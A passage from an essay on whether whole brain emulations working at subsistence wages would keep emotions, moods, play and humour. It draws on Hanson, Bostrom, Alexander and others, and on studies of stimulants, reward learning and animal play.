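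The rule applies to the whole cost of employing an emulation, including training and any extra pay, so a saving on hardware matters less when wages are higher. At the top of Hanson's range, wages are about four times the cost of hardware and utilities, so using 10% less hardware would reduce the cost of a worker by only about 2.5%.

Employers might also misjudge whether the saving outweighs the lost output, because the saving appears on the next hardware bill while the loss is harder to see. Suppose that each copy's output varies by about 10% from day to day for unrelated reasons. To detect a 0.1% difference in output between the old version and the new one, an employer would need to compare about 80,000 copies of each for a day. An employer with a million copies of one worker could easily do this, but the test could still miss the harm from removing a feeling that matters only once in ten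 years.

### Feelings that nobody builds

An emulation could lose feelings without anyone deciding to remove them. A brain scan doesn't include the heart, gut or glands, so someone has to model the body separately. If a crude model is enough for the emulation to do its job, the builders may never improve it.

BillK thinks uploaded people would lose their emotions. To keep them, each person would have to run a copy of the endocrine system, the glands that release hormones, which he considers unnecessary once there is no body to protect from danger. In his view, uploaded people would watch a mariachi band much as one watches a video, without being moved.

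Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* distinguishes between an "adequate" simulated body, which gives the brain enough of the right signals to function and act, and a convincing one, which feels nearly or exactly like the original. An emulation couldn't go long without any body, because people deprived of sensation or movement start to have trouble thinking and perceiving within a few days. But the roadmap treats an adequate body as enough for the first emulations, and suggests that the ability to feel pain from simulated inflammation may be "unnecessary verisimilitude". It also suggests that people might manage in merely adequate surroundings but would probably find them confining, so convincing surroundings might matter for their long-term mental health.

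Simulating a convincing body would still take far less computation than simulating a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom scaled up a simulation of 30 arm muscles twentyfold to cover the body's roughly 600 muscles, which gave about 10¹⁴ operations per second. More recently, Schons estimated in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a brain made of the simplest model neurons would need about 20,000 graphics processors and 10¹⁹ operations per second.

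| Model of the brain | Operations per second | Cost of the body as a share of the brain's |
|---|---:|---:|
| Groups of neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁵ | 10% |
| Individual firing neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁸ | 0.01% |
| Simplest model neurons (Schons) | 10¹⁹ | 0.001% |
| Detailed electrical model (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²² | 0.000001% |

This is almost the opposite of Moravec's view, in which the body and its surroundings take a thousand times more storage than the brain. Storage and processing are different, but the two views seem to disagree mainly about how much detail a body needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's simulated body only has to send the brain believable signals.

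The body would matter more if brains took much less computation to run. Suppose a good lawyer's brain could be run at 1,000 trillion (10¹⁵) operations per second. Convincing surroundings would take several hundred trillion more. If they took 300 trillion and her body took 100 trillion, the two would make up nearly 30% of the total. Her employer would then have a strong reason to give her a cruder body and a plainer office, though he had no reason to do so when her brain took a thousand times more computation.

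Even then, removing hormones would save little computation. Most of the computation for the body in this estimate goes to muscles and soft tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom count about 2,000 to 2,500 chemical compounds in the body, whose levels mostly change no faster than once every second or so. If a program spent a thousand operations a second on each of 2,500 compounds, it would use 2.5 million operations per second, less than a ten-millionth of what the simulated muscles need. Modeling how these chemicals vary from one organ to another would take more computation, but even a thousand times as much would be trivial.

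Emulations are more likely to lose their hormones because of the research needed to model them than because of the computation needed to simulate them. It takes years to find out what each hormone does to the brain, and an employer has no reason to pay for that research if the emulation already works. The easiest shortcut would be to hold hormone levels constant. An emulated lawyer would never get the surge of adrenaline that makes a person's heart pound, or the slow changes in mood that follow a meal or a bad night's sleep.

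It isn't clear how much feeling an emulation would lose if its body were left out. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two views. On one, a person's temperament and drives depend so much on her body chemistry that a faithful emulation has to reproduce it. On the other, hormones cause only passing states, while personality and long-term memories are in the brain, and people who lose limbs or organs remain themselves. Both could be true, since a lawyer might remain the same person but feel things less strongly. The musicians on beta-blockers, who were still afraid before a concert, suggest that the loss could be modest. But it could be greater without a body, since that would stop all of the body's signals and beta-blockers stop only some.

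Schons believes that any viable emulation has to include modulatory systems such as hormones, and says that no existing model has all the parts an emulation would need. If he is right, builders couldn't leave hormones out, but they could simulate them in only enough detail to make the emulations employable. That might be much less detail than the emulations would need to be moved by music.

### Would a disposition without feeling be cheaper?

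The argument that only dispositions that take little computation would survive assumes that a disposition takes less computation than a feeling that leads to the same behaviour. This is obviously true for a program written from scratch, since a single line of code can make it run another test whenever one fails. But a human brain has no place to put that line, and the ways people persist without enthusiasm don't all take little computation.

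A programmer who takes no interest in her work might spend a minute after each of 200 failed tests deciding whether to carry on. That would take up 200 minutes of an 11-hour day, or about 30%. A programmer who loves the puzzle would run the next test without having to decide. Her enthusiasm may depend on circuits that take up a fraction of a percent of her processing. If so, removing it would save the employer much less computation than the added indecision would use.

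An experienced lawyer checks the date on every lease out of habit, in almost no time and without any particular feeling. If most emulated work consisted of such tasks, habits could do most of what emotions do now, using little computation. Habits are less useful when something new goes wrong, so an employer might be able to remove much of the emotion from an emulation that checks leases, but not from one that investigates why leases keep going missing.

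Human motivation also seems efficient. A few hundred thousand dopamine cells can influence how much effort a person puts into almost any task. To replace them with separate habits, an employer would have to train one for every kind of task. The employer needs the dopamine signal, but the feeling may be something extra. If the feeling is simply what it is like to have that signal, there is no extra computation to remove. If it depends on additional activity in the cortex, removing that activity could save computation, but nobody knows how much, or whether the activity has other uses.

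An employer would have no computational reason to prefer weak feelings to strong ones. When the computer updates every cell at every step, joy takes as much computation as mild contentment. Strength matters more for the other two costs, but its effect depends on what the feeling is about. Two programmers might feel equally strongly, one about the fault she is trying to find and the other about a man who has left her. Both take the same computation to run, but the second spends an hour a day thinking about him, and on a subsistence wage she can't afford to lose that hour of work.

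## Which moods would employers choose if they could set them?

If a programmer's employer could set her mood, he could stop her brooding about the man who left her. He could also make her more interested in the bug she is looking for, or slightly afraid of missing it. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, argues that owners could adjust the moods of all emulated workers in this way. In a lightly regulated economy, investors who want the best return on their workers would choose those moods. To know how happy emulations would be, we would therefore have to know which mood makes them most productive in each job, rather than imagine how we would feel living their lives.

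People today are fairly happy, which might suggest that happiness helps them get things done. Bostrom cites worldwide surveys in which people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. In studies of how often people have recently had various good and bad feelings, the average balance is about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. But these averages describe people's lives in general, and people may feel worse at work, where BT's sales staff, for example, were often unhappy.

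Bostrom doesn't think we can infer much about emulations from such figures. Emulations might work longer hours than we do and be free of illness and bad smells, but an owner could give them a mood that had nothing to do with any of this. A better argument is that moderate happiness has helped people compete in most times and places, so it might help emulations too. But as Bostrom points out, what helped our ancestors may not help in new circumstances.

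He also suggests that we may have evolved to be more cheerful than is best for getting things done. Cheerful people seem healthy, well liked and confident about the future, which may have made our cheerful ancestors more popular. If so, an owner who cared only about output would make his workers gloomier, unless their cheerfulness still impressed somebody. It might impress clients for a while, but once everyone knows that owners set their workers' moods, clients can't infer from a lawyer's good cheer that her practice is doing well.

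Bostrom raised similar worries about play and love in a 2004 paper. He has since described two possible outcomes. Joyful people may be more prone to fanciful ideas, which employers wouldn't want in most jobs, so the most productive mood might be "a sullen or anxious fixation" on finishing the work without mistakes. He imagines a worker on a steep treadmill whose next break is her death, 49 years away. Or the best mood for most jobs might be joyful eagerness, and the happy workers could also have mountaintop palaces, because virtual scenery takes few resources to create. He doesn't claim to know which outcome is more likely. He would like someone to be able to step in if things go badly, and workers to be able to end lives that have become worse than not existing.

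The call-centre studies suggest that the most productive mood would depend on the job, since happier staff sold more at BT but answered fewer calls at the American retailer. A competitive employer would choose the more productive mood even for a 0.5% gain in output. If anxious lease checkers produced that much more than joyful ones, he would make them all anxious, even if he had ten million copies and their lives became much worse. If he could find no difference, he would probably leave their moods as they were in the original person.

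### Permanent stimulants and a switch for reward

Alexander thinks employers would choose concentration. Stimulants such as Adderall already help people focus, and their main drawbacks are addiction and harm to the body. An emulation has no biological body to harm, and an owner could replace an addicted emulation with a saved copy. The owner could also limit the effect to chosen parts of the brain. Alexander concludes that employers would have no reason not to keep every worker permanently on something better than Adderall. If an emulation started thinking about philosophy while drafting a contract, the employer would increase the dose.

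Alexander also expects wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward centres directly. In a person this takes expensive brain surgery, but in an emulation it might take a line of code. An emulation who controlled her own reward centres would have no need for leisure, but Alexander thinks one whose boss controlled them would be more abject than a slave. Combining this control with stimulants could produce workers who never thought about anything except their task and never wanted to. Alexander doesn't expect public disgust to prevent this, because employers could ignore the 99% who object and copy the 1% who don't.

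Trials of stimulants in healthy people give his first prediction only limited support. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a meta-analysis in which methylphenidate (Ritalin) had some effect on memory but didn't significantly improve attention or executive function. According to *The impact of neuroscience on society* (2015), methylphenidate and amphetamine help learning mainly when people have to recall the material later. The drugs might therefore be more useful to an emulation training for a job than to the copies who do it.

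Other results fit Alexander's view better. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* (2025) cites research in which methylphenidate made students more interested in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises. An employer would presumably like his lease checkers to be more interested in their work too. Modafinil, which keeps people awake, also seems to help tired people. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* describes a study of ten pilots who stayed awake for 37 hours and felt more alert and confident, and less depressed and angry, when they took the drug. But an employer of emulations wouldn't need a drug for tiredness, because he could start a rested copy.

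*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested stimulants on a task that takes careful thought. Forty healthy adults took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, each in a separate session at least a week apart. In each session, they tried to pack a knapsack with the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. They had 10 or 12 items to choose from and up to four minutes for each attempt.

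Such problems are harder than they look. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms and there are three items, one weighing 6 kilograms and worth 66 dollars, and two weighing 5 kilograms and worth 50 dollars each. The first item is worth the most per kilogram, but packing it leaves no room for another. The best choice is to take the other two, for a total of 100 dollars. A manager faces the same kind of problem when she decides which of twelve projects to fund from one budget.

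Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine made people try harder. On methylphenidate, they took around 50% longer on average, according to Good Morning America's *'Smart' drugs may backfire when used as cognitive enhancers, study finds*, and spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones when given the placebo. They also moved items in or out of the knapsack about six more times. Modafinil's effects on effort were smaller and could have been due to chance. Despite the extra effort, people on the drugs were no more likely to find the best answer, and the knapsacks they submitted were worth slightly less on average.

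The value gained per move also fell with all three drugs. Extra moves alone explain part of that fall, because someone who makes more moves to pack the same knapsack gains less from each one. The first full knapsack people packed also had fewer items in common with the best one, which is better evidence of worse thinking. A researcher quoted by the University of Cambridge said that the extra exertion caused "more erratic thinking".

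The drugs seem to have hurt the best performers most. People who gained more than average per move on the placebo tended to gain less than average per move on each of the drugs, with a correlation of −0.43 for methylphenidate. If this holds more generally, stimulants would be especially unsuitable for an employer whose workers are all copies of exceptional people.

The volunteers took only one dose of each drug, though, at the high end of what doctors prescribe. An owner could try a thousand smaller doses on a thousand copies of the same person, and limit each dose to a few groups of cells. So the trial casts doubt on Alexander's claim that employers would have no reason to avoid stimulants, but it doesn't rule out that they would find a better adjustment.

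An employer who controlled a worker's reward centres would still have to decide what to reward. If he gave a lawyer pleasure all the time, she would have no more reason to work than to sit still. If he gave it to her for each finished clause, she would finish clauses quickly and ignore the flaw she had noticed on the previous page. He would like to reward good judgement, but he often can't tell whether she has shown any until years later, whereas she would feel uneasy about the flaw straight away. At least in jobs where output is hard to count, this is a reason for employers to repair and reuse workers' existing feelings, as Hanson suggested in his reply to Alexander on Overcoming Bias.

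### Hunger and frustration

Emulations might keep strong feelings and be worse off for it. In *True Em Grit*, Hanson responds to readers who thought that poor emulations would live pleasantly, with cheap virtual luxuries and no bodies to feel hunger or pain. He argues that emulations would still need resources and that their minds and bodies would accumulate errors, so it would be useful for them to feel hunger when they needed more resources and pain when something in them had gone wrong. They might also redirect their desire for sex and children towards making copies. He therefore expects them to feel "hunger, pain, desire, and deep frustration".

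Hanson still thinks emulations might be happy on average, but with the kind of happiness he associates with farmers, who depended on self-control, religion and a sense of honour. Religious emulations, for example, might more easily accept deletion when a more efficient version of them arrived. This view is gloomier than the one in *The Age of Em*, where he wrote that emulations need not suffer hunger or pain. Both views could be true, since most people in rich countries can feel hunger but seldom go hungry for long.

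Whether an emulation needs to feel hunger depends on who pays for her hardware. If she pays for it herself, a nagging hunger for resources could save her life, because her computer stops if she forgets to pay. If her employer pays, only he needs to know when the bill is due. Pain is easier to replace, because a technician can check her software for errors and repair them while she is switched off.

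Frustration would be the hardest of these feelings to do without, since it makes people give up on methods that aren't working. It could also become permanent if selection favours emulations who badly want more copies of themselves and there isn't enough hardware to run them all. Most emulations would then never get what they want most. An owner who decides which workers to copy could avoid this by choosing people who only want to do a good day's work.

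### Threats and docile workers

Caplan expects most emulations to be effectively slaves, with little human personality. He reasons that most people wouldn't regard emulations as human, and neither would the law. At first, humans would decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, so they could copy docile people and force the copies to work. To avoid setting quotas too high, an owner could give a few dozen copies life-or-death reasons to excel, see what they achieved, and threaten the other copies with horrible pain for achieving less.

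Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, doubted that the owner would know so much. If a human owner checked on fast emulations once a day, the emulations would live through three or four years between checks, about as long as the longest sea voyages a few centuries ago. The owner could assign emulated managers to check more often, but McCluskey expected them to sympathize with their workers as human managers do.

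Historical slavery gives some idea of when pain works. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguishes work that mainly takes effort from work that mainly takes care. In his model, threats of pain suit the first kind and ordinary rewards suit the second. Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, reached a similar conclusion from a quick review of the economic literature. Owners used pain to make slaves row galleys, dig silver and pick cotton. In jobs that needed attention, creativity or a pleasant manner, slaves more often controlled the details of their work, seldom suffered pain and could earn money, in some cases enough to buy their freedom. (Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of the review's statements are wrong and others open to dispute.)

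This is a better reply to Caplan than evidence about modern offices, because slaves couldn't quit. But owners also treated some slaves more gently because those slaves could escape or do secret damage. An emulation might have no way to escape, but she could still do damage. For example, a lawyer who hated her owner could leave a flaw in a contract that nobody would notice for ten years.

The cost of coercion could also cancel the small gain Hanson thinks an owner would get from slavery. A commenter on Hanson's review considered emulations who earn only 0.1% more than they cost to run. If watching and punishing them cost another 0.1%, the owner would gain nothing by enslaving them.

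Caplan's two predictions also fit together less well than they seem to, because an owner has little need to threaten docile workers. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson says Caplan thinks that only disappointing their masters would disturb emulations, not events in their own lives. Such emulations would work hard without threats of torture. Another reader of Caplan's post suggested going further and copying people who enjoy serving others. An owner who could set moods might not need to find such people, because he could make a lawyer enjoy working on leases instead of making her afraid to stop.

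### Could reward replace punishment?

The simple model of learning described earlier gives no reason why anyone has to suffer in order to learn. In that model, a worker compares each result *R* with her expectation *V*. If her employer raises both by the same amount *k*, then

$$(R+k)-(V+k)=R-V$$

so the difference she learns from stays the same. The difference between the values of any two options doesn't change either, so she makes the same choices. A programmer whose days ranged from −5 to +5 would behave just like one whose days ranged from +5 to +15. Shlegeris (2016) starts from this fact and asks why animals feel anything below zero.

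Replacing individual punishments with rewards can encourage the harm that the punishments were meant to prevent. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* quotes Len Schubert's example of a designer who wants a robot to look after an injured leg and gives it pleasure for doing so. The robot would probably try to get injured. Similarly, an emulated programmer who felt joy whenever she repaired a fault, and never felt bad about causing one, might start leaving faults in her code.

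Raising every feeling by the same amount would avoid this problem, but Schubert doubts that it would remove the pain. If the injured robot still yelled for help exactly as before, it might still be suffering, whatever number its designer had assigned to the feeling. The Reducing Suffering article agrees that changing only the numbers would make no difference, but notes that people with quite different usual levels of happiness can do the same jobs, and that a teacher can motivate students by entertaining them or by threatening to fail them. So an employer could probably replace much of a worker's suffering with pleasure, though perhaps not all of it.

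Punishment may have seemed more effective than it is because it often carries more information. In early experiments where rats or people chose between two options, they learned faster from negative feedback than from positive. Someone who learns that her choice was wrong knows that the other one was right, while someone who learns that it was right may just have been lucky. A study found no difference in learning speed when people had four options. An employer could give a worker the same information by telling her she had made a mistake, without making it hurt.

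Raising all of a worker's feelings does change her behaviour if she can stop working. She will quit when every hour feels worse than nothing, and she has a reason to stay when every hour feels good. Employers therefore have to make jobs feel better than the alternatives only if their workers are free to leave. Very pleasant work could also cause trouble, because copies who exist for only a day might enjoy it so much that they object to being deleted.

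### Is pain cheaper than pleasure?

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) compares the most pleasure a computer could produce from a joule of energy with the most pain. He expects the two amounts to be equal, by symmetry. For humans, the pain of a deadly injury may be greater than the pleasure of sex, but he thinks this is because an animal loses far more offspring by dying than it gains by having sex once. A designer could make minds with much stronger pleasures.

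In the comments, Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that stimulating a few nerves easily causes horrific pain, while pleasure seems hard to produce. Shulman replied that evolution could connect pain directly to certain nerves because damage is easy to detect in one place, and that artificial minds needn't copy this arrangement. That seems a fair answer for minds designed from scratch, but an emulation does copy it, so the first technicians to adjust one might find it much easier to cause pain than pleasure.

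Knutsson (2017) thinks Shulman's question is too unclear to answer. He argues that comparing how much pleasure and pain a computer would produce per joule requires deciding what counts as a unit of each, just as comparing fear and pride would. He adds that Shulman leaves out the cost of creating the hardware and software, which might be lower for pain. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding argues that intense suffering seems to have helped animals compete, so it might also help future minds in a competitive world.

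Vinding's argument is more relevant to employers than Shulman's, which sets aside the use of pain and pleasure to control behaviour. Employers want the best work for their money and don't care how much pleasure each joule produces. Shlegeris models something closer to their problem. He borrows the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's idea that pleasure and suffering both use an animal's energy, which would explain why animals feel neutral most of the time.

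In the model, an owner trains a robot to collect rubbish, and each unit of reward or punishment costs him a dollar. The robot brings back 10, 11 or 13 pieces, each equally often. If he treats 10 as neutral and rewards every piece above it, he pays 0, 1 or 3 dollars. If he treats 11 as neutral, he pays one dollar to punish the worst result, nothing for the middle one and two dollars to reward the best. This is cheaper on average. When cost rises in proportion to strength, the cheapest neutral point is always the median result, so the robot's average feeling is

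$$\text{mean} - \text{median} = 11.33 - 11 = 0.33$$

This is positive, so the robot is happy on average, though the owner only wanted to save money. The result would differ for other jobs. Suppose a bridge inspector scores 10 on nine days out of ten, and 0 on the day she misses a crack. A researcher scores 0 on nine days and 10 on the day she discovers something. The table shows how each would feel on average if the owner chose the cheapest neutral point.

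| How the cost of a feeling rises with its strength | Inspector's average feeling | Researcher's average feeling |
|---|---:|---:|
| In proportion to strength | −1 | +1 |
| With the square of strength | 0 | 0 |
| With the fourth power of strength | +2.2 | −2.2 |

In the first row, the inspector feels nothing on her good days and terrible on the bad one, while the researcher feels nothing until she makes her discovery, which delights her. In the last row, strong feelings are so expensive that the owner moves the neutral point to make feelings on the rare day less extreme. Most of the time, the inspector then feels fairly good and the researcher feels fairly bad.

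But a strong feeling in an emulation may take no more computation than a weak one, as the previous section explained, so the owner might save no processing by choosing one neutral point over another. He might still avoid pain because it distracts workers, or choose pleasure because more people would agree to be copied. If neither affected his profits, even a weak law or a slight preference among customers could lead him to choose the happier setting.

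### Choosing people or changing them

Hanson later added a note to *True Em Grit* because many readers expected owners to modify emulations into "happy slaves". He agreed that people would probably try this and make emulations somewhat more cooperative, but he guessed that choosing a few people out of billions would matter much more. He expects owners to select mostly for very high ability. They would need little selection to find people who accept low pay and strict routines, because farming has already selected for humans who can adapt to such lives.

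The arithmetic supports him on this point. An employer who wanted to copy 300 people from the most contented tenth of humanity would be choosing from 800 million people instead of eight billion. If contentment and ability were unrelated, the minimum ability would fall only from about 5.4 standard deviations above average to about 5. The employer could have very contented workers without altering anyone's mind, and they would be almost as able as the best available.

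However, his competitors could copy the same 300 people. Choosing originals would then no longer give anyone an advantage, but an adjustment that raised output by 1% would. Adjustment could therefore determine how emulations feel even if it accounted for only a small part of the difference in productivity between them and us. Hanson's own predictions also seem to depend on adjusting emulations, since no recruiter could find a living person who feels hungry when she runs short of hardware.

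He is probably right about the first emulations, when technicians would know little about changing moods and could easily make an excellent worker worse, as stimulants seem to have done in the knapsack trial. But by the time his 1000 tweaks were available, employers would know a lot about setting moods, and competition would give them a strong reason to do it.

### Is joy worth less if an owner chose it?

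Suppose an owner chooses joy and makes a million lawyers love drafting leases. Rawlette argues in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* that pleasure is good in itself, and on that view the lawyers' joy is worth as much as anyone else's. The lawyers didn't choose what they love, but people don't choose the genes and upbringing that make them enjoy music either. Pummer (2017) contrasts hedonists, who think pleasure is the only thing good for a person in itself, with pluralists, who think it is one of several. A pluralist could agree that the lawyers' joy is good for them but think their lives lack something else, such as the freedom to develop interests in anything besides leases. Bostrom allows that the outcome could be deeply objectionable even if every worker were constantly pleased. According to Alexander, the best one could say of a world that used wireheading liberally is that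 it would be a "lite" version of turning everything into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He doesn't mean this as praise, though some hedonists would see it as praise.

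## Would play, humour and love survive?

An emulation might love its work and still never play a game, tell a joke or fall in love. People mostly do these things for their own sake, so their survival is a separate test of whether emulations would keep strong feelings. If an emulated programmer is excited about a software fault, she works on it, and her employer can see the benefit. If she spends the evening playing cards and laughing with her sister, she may feel more than she did all day, but her hardware costs just as much to run and produces nothing anyone can sell.

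### All work and no fun

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes a future he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun". He lists activities people enjoy for their own sake, including humour, love, games, art, dancing and sport. We want to do these things because people who wanted to do them left more descendants. Emulations would reproduce by copying themselves, and those that spread fastest might do nothing but "non-stop high-intensity drudgery". Bostrom imagines them improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of economic output. They might be conscious, but he thinks their world would lack much of what gives life value.

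Bostrom offers this as a reason to doubt that evolution will keep going in directions we like, not as a prediction. He points out that our desires already fit our circumstances badly. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, and hardly anyone does. Human desires change slowly because a child takes about fifteen years to grow up, but the number of emulations could double in days, so selection could act on their desires much sooner.

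Bostrom also assumes that some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could, and would happily give up leisure to do it. If he is right, employers could get workers with little interest in play just by choosing whom to copy.

The work might be less dreary than it sounds. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that improving the eighth decimal place could take difficult intellectual skills, which a suitable mind would enjoy using. That seems right, since some mathematicians already love work of this kind. But minds that enjoyed their work could still lose card games and marriage.

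The answer also depends on what "survive" means. Bostrom distinguishes two ways emulations with hobbies could lose to those without. They could run out of resources and die out, or their numbers could stay the same while the others multiply. Suppose there are a million of each kind and only those without hobbies multiply. After that group has doubled twenty times, there are still a million emulations with hobbies, but they make up about one in a million of the population.

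### Showing off

One evolutionary explanation for apparently useless behaviour is that it shows off qualities that others can't easily see. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a fit peacock can survive, so peahens benefit from preferring it. A man who makes a whole dinner table laugh shows that he is quick-witted more convincingly than by saying so. If emulations still needed to show off such qualities, they might keep joking and dancing even if neither helped them work.

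Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that showing off would preserve play, humour and love. Many of the showy displays in nature exist to attract mates, and emulations don't need mates to reproduce. Emulations might also have better ways to prove what they are like. Professional lenders rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches, and an auditor might be able to inspect an emulated mind directly. Finally, showing off doesn't have to produce anything we would miss. At potlatch ceremonies, for example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying large amounts of their own wealth in public.

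The second reason seems especially strong for emulations, since a lawyer's other copies would already have a track record. Hanson partly agrees. He expects emulations to show off less than we do, because they would be poorer and would know one another better. But he also expects families of copies to pay for their young members to do impressive things, which many older copies could then boast about. This might keep some art going, but it wouldn't take many artists, because a million copies could be proud of a famous symphony that one young copy wrote.

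### Play among animals with little to spare

Hanson argues in *Play Will Persist*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that play would survive. Foragers and farmers lived near subsistence and still played a lot. Many animals also play, including birds, turtles, fish and some invertebrates, and almost all of them have had to compete to survive.

Play also uses energy that young animals could otherwise use to grow. Hanson quotes estimates that it takes 2 to 15% of their daily calories. Play can be dangerous too. A researcher named Harcourt watched sea lions attack young fur seals 102 times and kill 26 of them. Of the 26, 22 had been playing in shallow pools just before the attack and seemed not to notice other seals fleeing nearby. Hanson argues that an activity with such large drawbacks must also bring large benefits, or animals would have stopped doing it.

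How dangerous play was for the seals depends on how much of their time exposed to sea lions they spent playing. If it was a third, an hour of play was about 11 times as dangerous as an hour of anything else, but if it was 85%, play was no more dangerous. The claim that play slows growth is easier to accept. *Playing on the Edge of the Sea*, by Llamazares-Martín and Palagi, cites a study of young Assamese macaques in which those that played more grew less.

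According to *Maternal ranging strategies facilitate offspring social play at energetic cost*, wild orangutan mothers in Borneo adjust their routes over several days so that their young can meet others of a similar age. On days when the young play, the mothers travel further and eat less. They probably wouldn't do this if play were useless.

Hanson shows that play has been useful, but not that it is hard to get rid of. According to a passage he quotes, play evolved several times, and many groups of animals later reduced or lost it. Selection seems able to remove play when its disadvantages outweigh its benefits, which is what Bostrom fears.

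### Spare time

A reader of the post on Overcoming Bias objected that animals near subsistence may have plenty of free time. If a tiger's territory provides one prey animal a day, enough to fill her, hunting for longer would only waste energy, so she can rest or play without giving anything up. Human foragers couldn't store extra food and had nobody to trade it with, since every tribe nearby had much the same things.

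An emulation is in a different position, because she can sell every hour. If she spends a share *p* of her running time on play, her output in each remaining hour has to rise by

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

to make up for it. Play that takes 2% of her time has to make her about 2% more productive, and play that takes 15% has to make her nearly 18% more productive. (The animal figures are for calories rather than hours, so this is only a rough comparison.)

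Chimpanzees in Uganda's Kibale National Park behave much as the objection suggests. Harvard Gazette's *Importance of play for young chimpanzees and their mothers* describes ten years of observations in which adults stopped playing with one another when good fruit was scarce and concentrated on finding figs and leaves, though mothers kept playing with their young. *Calves fed more milk prioritise play over feeding in a hole-board test* finds that hungry calves also put food before play. *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*, however, reports that captive otters juggled stones more when they were hungry, perhaps because juggling is a sort of misdirected foraging.

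But an emulation whose subsistence wage covers her hardware every day is more like a chimpanzee who always finds just enough fruit than one who goes hungry. She may want to play as much as anyone, but she competes with others who will do her job without playing.

Farmers are a closer comparison, because they could often grow more by working longer. The same reader thought that religion had protected their leisure, for example by forbidding work on Sundays. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied by asking how religions everywhere had happened to create leisure by accident. I don't think either has the whole answer. The ban on Sunday work was presumably needed because each farmer could gain by working. But villages that kept the rule may have done better than villages that didn't, perhaps because people who sang and feasted together were more willing to help one another with the harvest.

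Hanson thinks that emulations might sing in groups more than we do, so some of this leisure might return as ritual. However, another commenter noted that farm work is seasonal, and that ancient Egypt had enough idle labour to build pyramids. Emulated office workers, such as those in a law firm, would have no off-season to free up time in this way.

### What would a copied adult gain from playing?

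In his post, Hanson says play may help animals and people practise the usual ways of doing things, discover new ones, show loyalty, build trust, coordinate and establish rank. It may also let people say indirectly what they would rather not say outright. He thinks emulations would still need to do all these things.

Practice is the benefit of play that emulated workers would need least. An emulated surgeon would already have her skills, and a reader of Hanson's post argued that adult animals play much less than young ones for the same reason, because they have already learned what play teaches. *The practicality of practice* mentions another possible reason why young mammals play so much: their mothers' milk gives them a reliable supply of energy. Hanson expects emulated children to be rare, because one child can grow up and be copied into a million workers. That child might play as much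 as any human child, and all of her copies would benefit from it without playing themselves.

Hanson replies that humans keep youthful features and habits, including play, throughout their lives, so what is useful for young animals is useful for adult humans. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi give bonobos and ring-tailed lemurs as examples of other species that play as adults, while adult lowland gorillas usually avoid play because a play fight can turn into a real one. In *Quantitative aspects of harbour seal (Phoca vitulina) play*, Renouf and Lawson (1987) found that young harbour seals played only marginally more often than adults.

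The best evidence that play helps adults work together comes from wild chimpanzees in the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast. In *Social play fosters cooperation in wild adult chimpanzees*, Samuni, Mielke and colleagues (2024) studied 57 adults and found that they were more likely to play before hunting monkeys or defending their territory. Those who had played together were then more likely to take part in the hunt or defence together. The chimpanzees also played more with partners they had recently quarrelled with. According to Science News' *For adult chimps, playing may be more important than previously thought*, the adults played on about 40% of the days when researchers watched them.

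This doesn't prove that play caused the cooperation. Chimpanzees that were already friendly or in high spirits might have been more willing both to play and to hunt. They also played mostly when food was more available, which fits the objection about spare time. Still, this play is hard to explain as practice for the young. A team of emulated engineers might similarly cooperate better if they played a game before starting a difficult project.

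Their employer might need them to play that game only once, though. Hanson expects emulations to be copied in whole teams that, in large labour markets, would almost never break up. If a game makes six engineers trust one another, the employer can save all six afterwards and start a thousand copies of the team that already have that trust. Play would stay useful for longer where emulations often work with strangers, or where a team has been together long enough to quarrel.

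Discoveries are harder to make in advance, as with the lawyer whose mind wandered to an old dispute. But an employer might need only a few chemists who try odd combinations for fun, since the other chemists can read about what those few find.

Alternatively, play might survive without much feeling. The reader who expected leisure to disappear made an exception for "forced, work related" play, along with luxuries for the richest. *Nuancing ‘Emotional’ Social Play* suggests that adult animals may use play to compete without fighting, and that its emotional value may differ between kinds of play. But Hanson quotes a definition of play as voluntary, pleasurable or rewarding in itself. Engineers who play because their manager told them to may not come to trust one another.

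### Two hours of cards and a ten-second joke

Copying could also greatly reduce the share of time that play takes up. Suppose a lawyer spends two hours playing cards, which leaves her rested and cheerful. If one copy of her then works for ten hours, the game has taken up 17% of the total time. If her employer instead starts 50 copies of her as she is when the game ends, and each works for ten hours, the game has taken up two hours out of 502, or 0.4%. It would then increase total output even if it made each copy only half a percent more productive.

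So play could be worth the time it takes and still be almost absent from emulations' lives. All 50 would remember playing cards that morning, although the game happened only once. Apart from those two hours, their whole day would be work. This is close to Bostrom's second way of losing, since play continues but makes up a tiny share of what anyone does.

Humour has a better chance of surviving in working hours because it takes so little time. If a lawyer makes 20 joking remarks a day and each takes ten seconds, that is less than half a percent of a 12-hour day. A joke can also be useful. Suppose the lawyer's colleague always promises a contract in two days and delivers it in a week. If she asks whether he means two days on Earth or on Venus, he can laugh and change his estimate without being accused of anything.

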